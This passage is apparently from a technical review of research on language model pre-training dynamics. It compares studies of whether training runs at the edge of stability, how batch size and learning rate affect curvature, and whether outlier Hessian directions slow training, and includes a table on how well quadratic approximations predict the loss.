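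### Does pre-training reach the stability limit?

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated AdamW on it at a range of learning rates. They used the same sequence of batches each time, so the simulations included batch noise.

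Negative curvature would make such a simulation diverge at any learning rate, since the weights would keep accelerating downhill. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues raised all the eigenvalues by just enough to make the lowest one zero. The simulations then often stayed bounded at the learning rate used in training but diverged at a slightly higher one, which means that training was at the edge of stability at those checkpoints.

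Cutting the learning rate and using small batches both moved training away from the edge. After a large enough cut, the simulations stayed bounded for the rest of the run. With small batches, they stayed bounded after the early phase at every learning rate tested. In one set of runs, training was often at the edge with batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences, and much less often with 256.

Meterez and colleagues dispute the second finding. They varied both the learning rate and the batch size, and ran each simulation for up to 10% of the training data. With batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, training was within about a factor of two of instability. At the two smaller sizes, halving the batch had about the same effect as doubling the learning rate, which suggests noise was the cause. At 1,024, only the learning rate mattered. Meterez and colleagues point out that Cai and colleagues ran their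 simulations for at most 50 steps, which covers very little text when batches are small and could miss a slow instability.

The longer simulations seem the better test for small batches, but they have a weakness too. When Meterez and colleagues froze Adam's divisors, rare tokens caused such large spikes that nearly every run diverged, so the researchers removed the 1% of text sequences with the most extreme preconditioned curvature.

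The two groups also disagree about negative curvature in the preconditioned Hessian. After warmup, Cai and colleagues found that the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones with batches of 64, and much larger with batches of 1,024. This may be because Meterez and colleagues used different Adam settings. They averaged squared gradients over a longer period and used no weight decay, both of which could affect how many units stay inactive and how small Adam's divisors for those units become.

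In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) used power iteration to track the sharpness of larger models during training. They started each estimate from the previous step's top eigenvector, so five Hessian-vector products per step were enough. In a four-layer transformer, this eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per step. This is compatible with the large changes seen under Adam in small networks, because small turns add up over hundreds of steps.

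They trained transformers with 8, 16 and 32 layers (640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights) at a deliberately high learning rate of 0.008. The smallest model trained smoothly. In the other two, the raw and preconditioned sharpness surged during learning-rate warmup, and training diverged.

Ramasinghe and colleagues tested whether lower curvature would help by starting training with half the layers switched off and adding the rest after warmup. The 1-billion-weight model then trained stably on all three text collections, while the unmodified model diverged on two of them and did badly on the third. This supports a causal role for curvature, but switching off layers also changes how signals and gradients pass through the network.

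### Do outliers slow the training of language models?

As with image classifiers, training close to the stability limit does not show that outliers are slowing a language model down. Training can even continue above the limit. In a run with a peak learning rate of 0.04, Cai and colleagues estimated that the highest stable rate was about a tenth of the rate in use. The model still trained, but ended with a higher loss.

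The 2019 argument that outliers slow training relied on a quadratic loss. Meterez and colleagues tested how well such a loss predicts language model training. At each checkpoint, they built a quadratic approximation of the loss from the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature, and trained on it for another 10% of the run. They put the resulting weights back into the real model and measured its loss. The table gives the share of the full run over which the predicted fall in loss was within 10% of the real one. This share can't exceed 10%, because training on each approximation lasted only that long.

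| Checkpoint | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 8.4% | 10.0% |

The quadratic model worked well late in training, when the learning rate was low, but poorly in the first half and in runs with a constant learning rate. Conditioning arguments are therefore more reliable near the end of training than early on, when most instabilities occur.

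Meterez and colleagues also provide evidence on Ghorbani and colleagues' assumption that much of the remaining loss lies in the flat directions. On a quadratic loss, the loss that can still be removed along eigenvector i is gᵢ²/(2λᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient along that eigenvector. At the end of training, this quantity declined very slowly with rank i, roughly as i^−0.1 to i^−0.2 for the preconditioned Gauss–Newton matrix. If that pattern held across 10 million directions, the top 8,192 would contain less than 1% of the remaining loss. The decline was steeper for the preconditioned Hessian, where the same calculation gives at most about 6%.

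This supports the 2019 claim about where the remaining loss lies, at least for one small language model late in training, but it does not show that the outliers keep the loss there. Testing that would require comparing two language models with different preconditioned outliers but similar flat directions and the same learning rate, which none of these studies does. They also do not test the batch normalisation result, because language models normally use layer normalisation or a similar method. The best evidence on gradient concentration in transformers is still Song and colleagues' experiment on 1,000 sentences, in which removing the outlier directions from the updates did not slow training.
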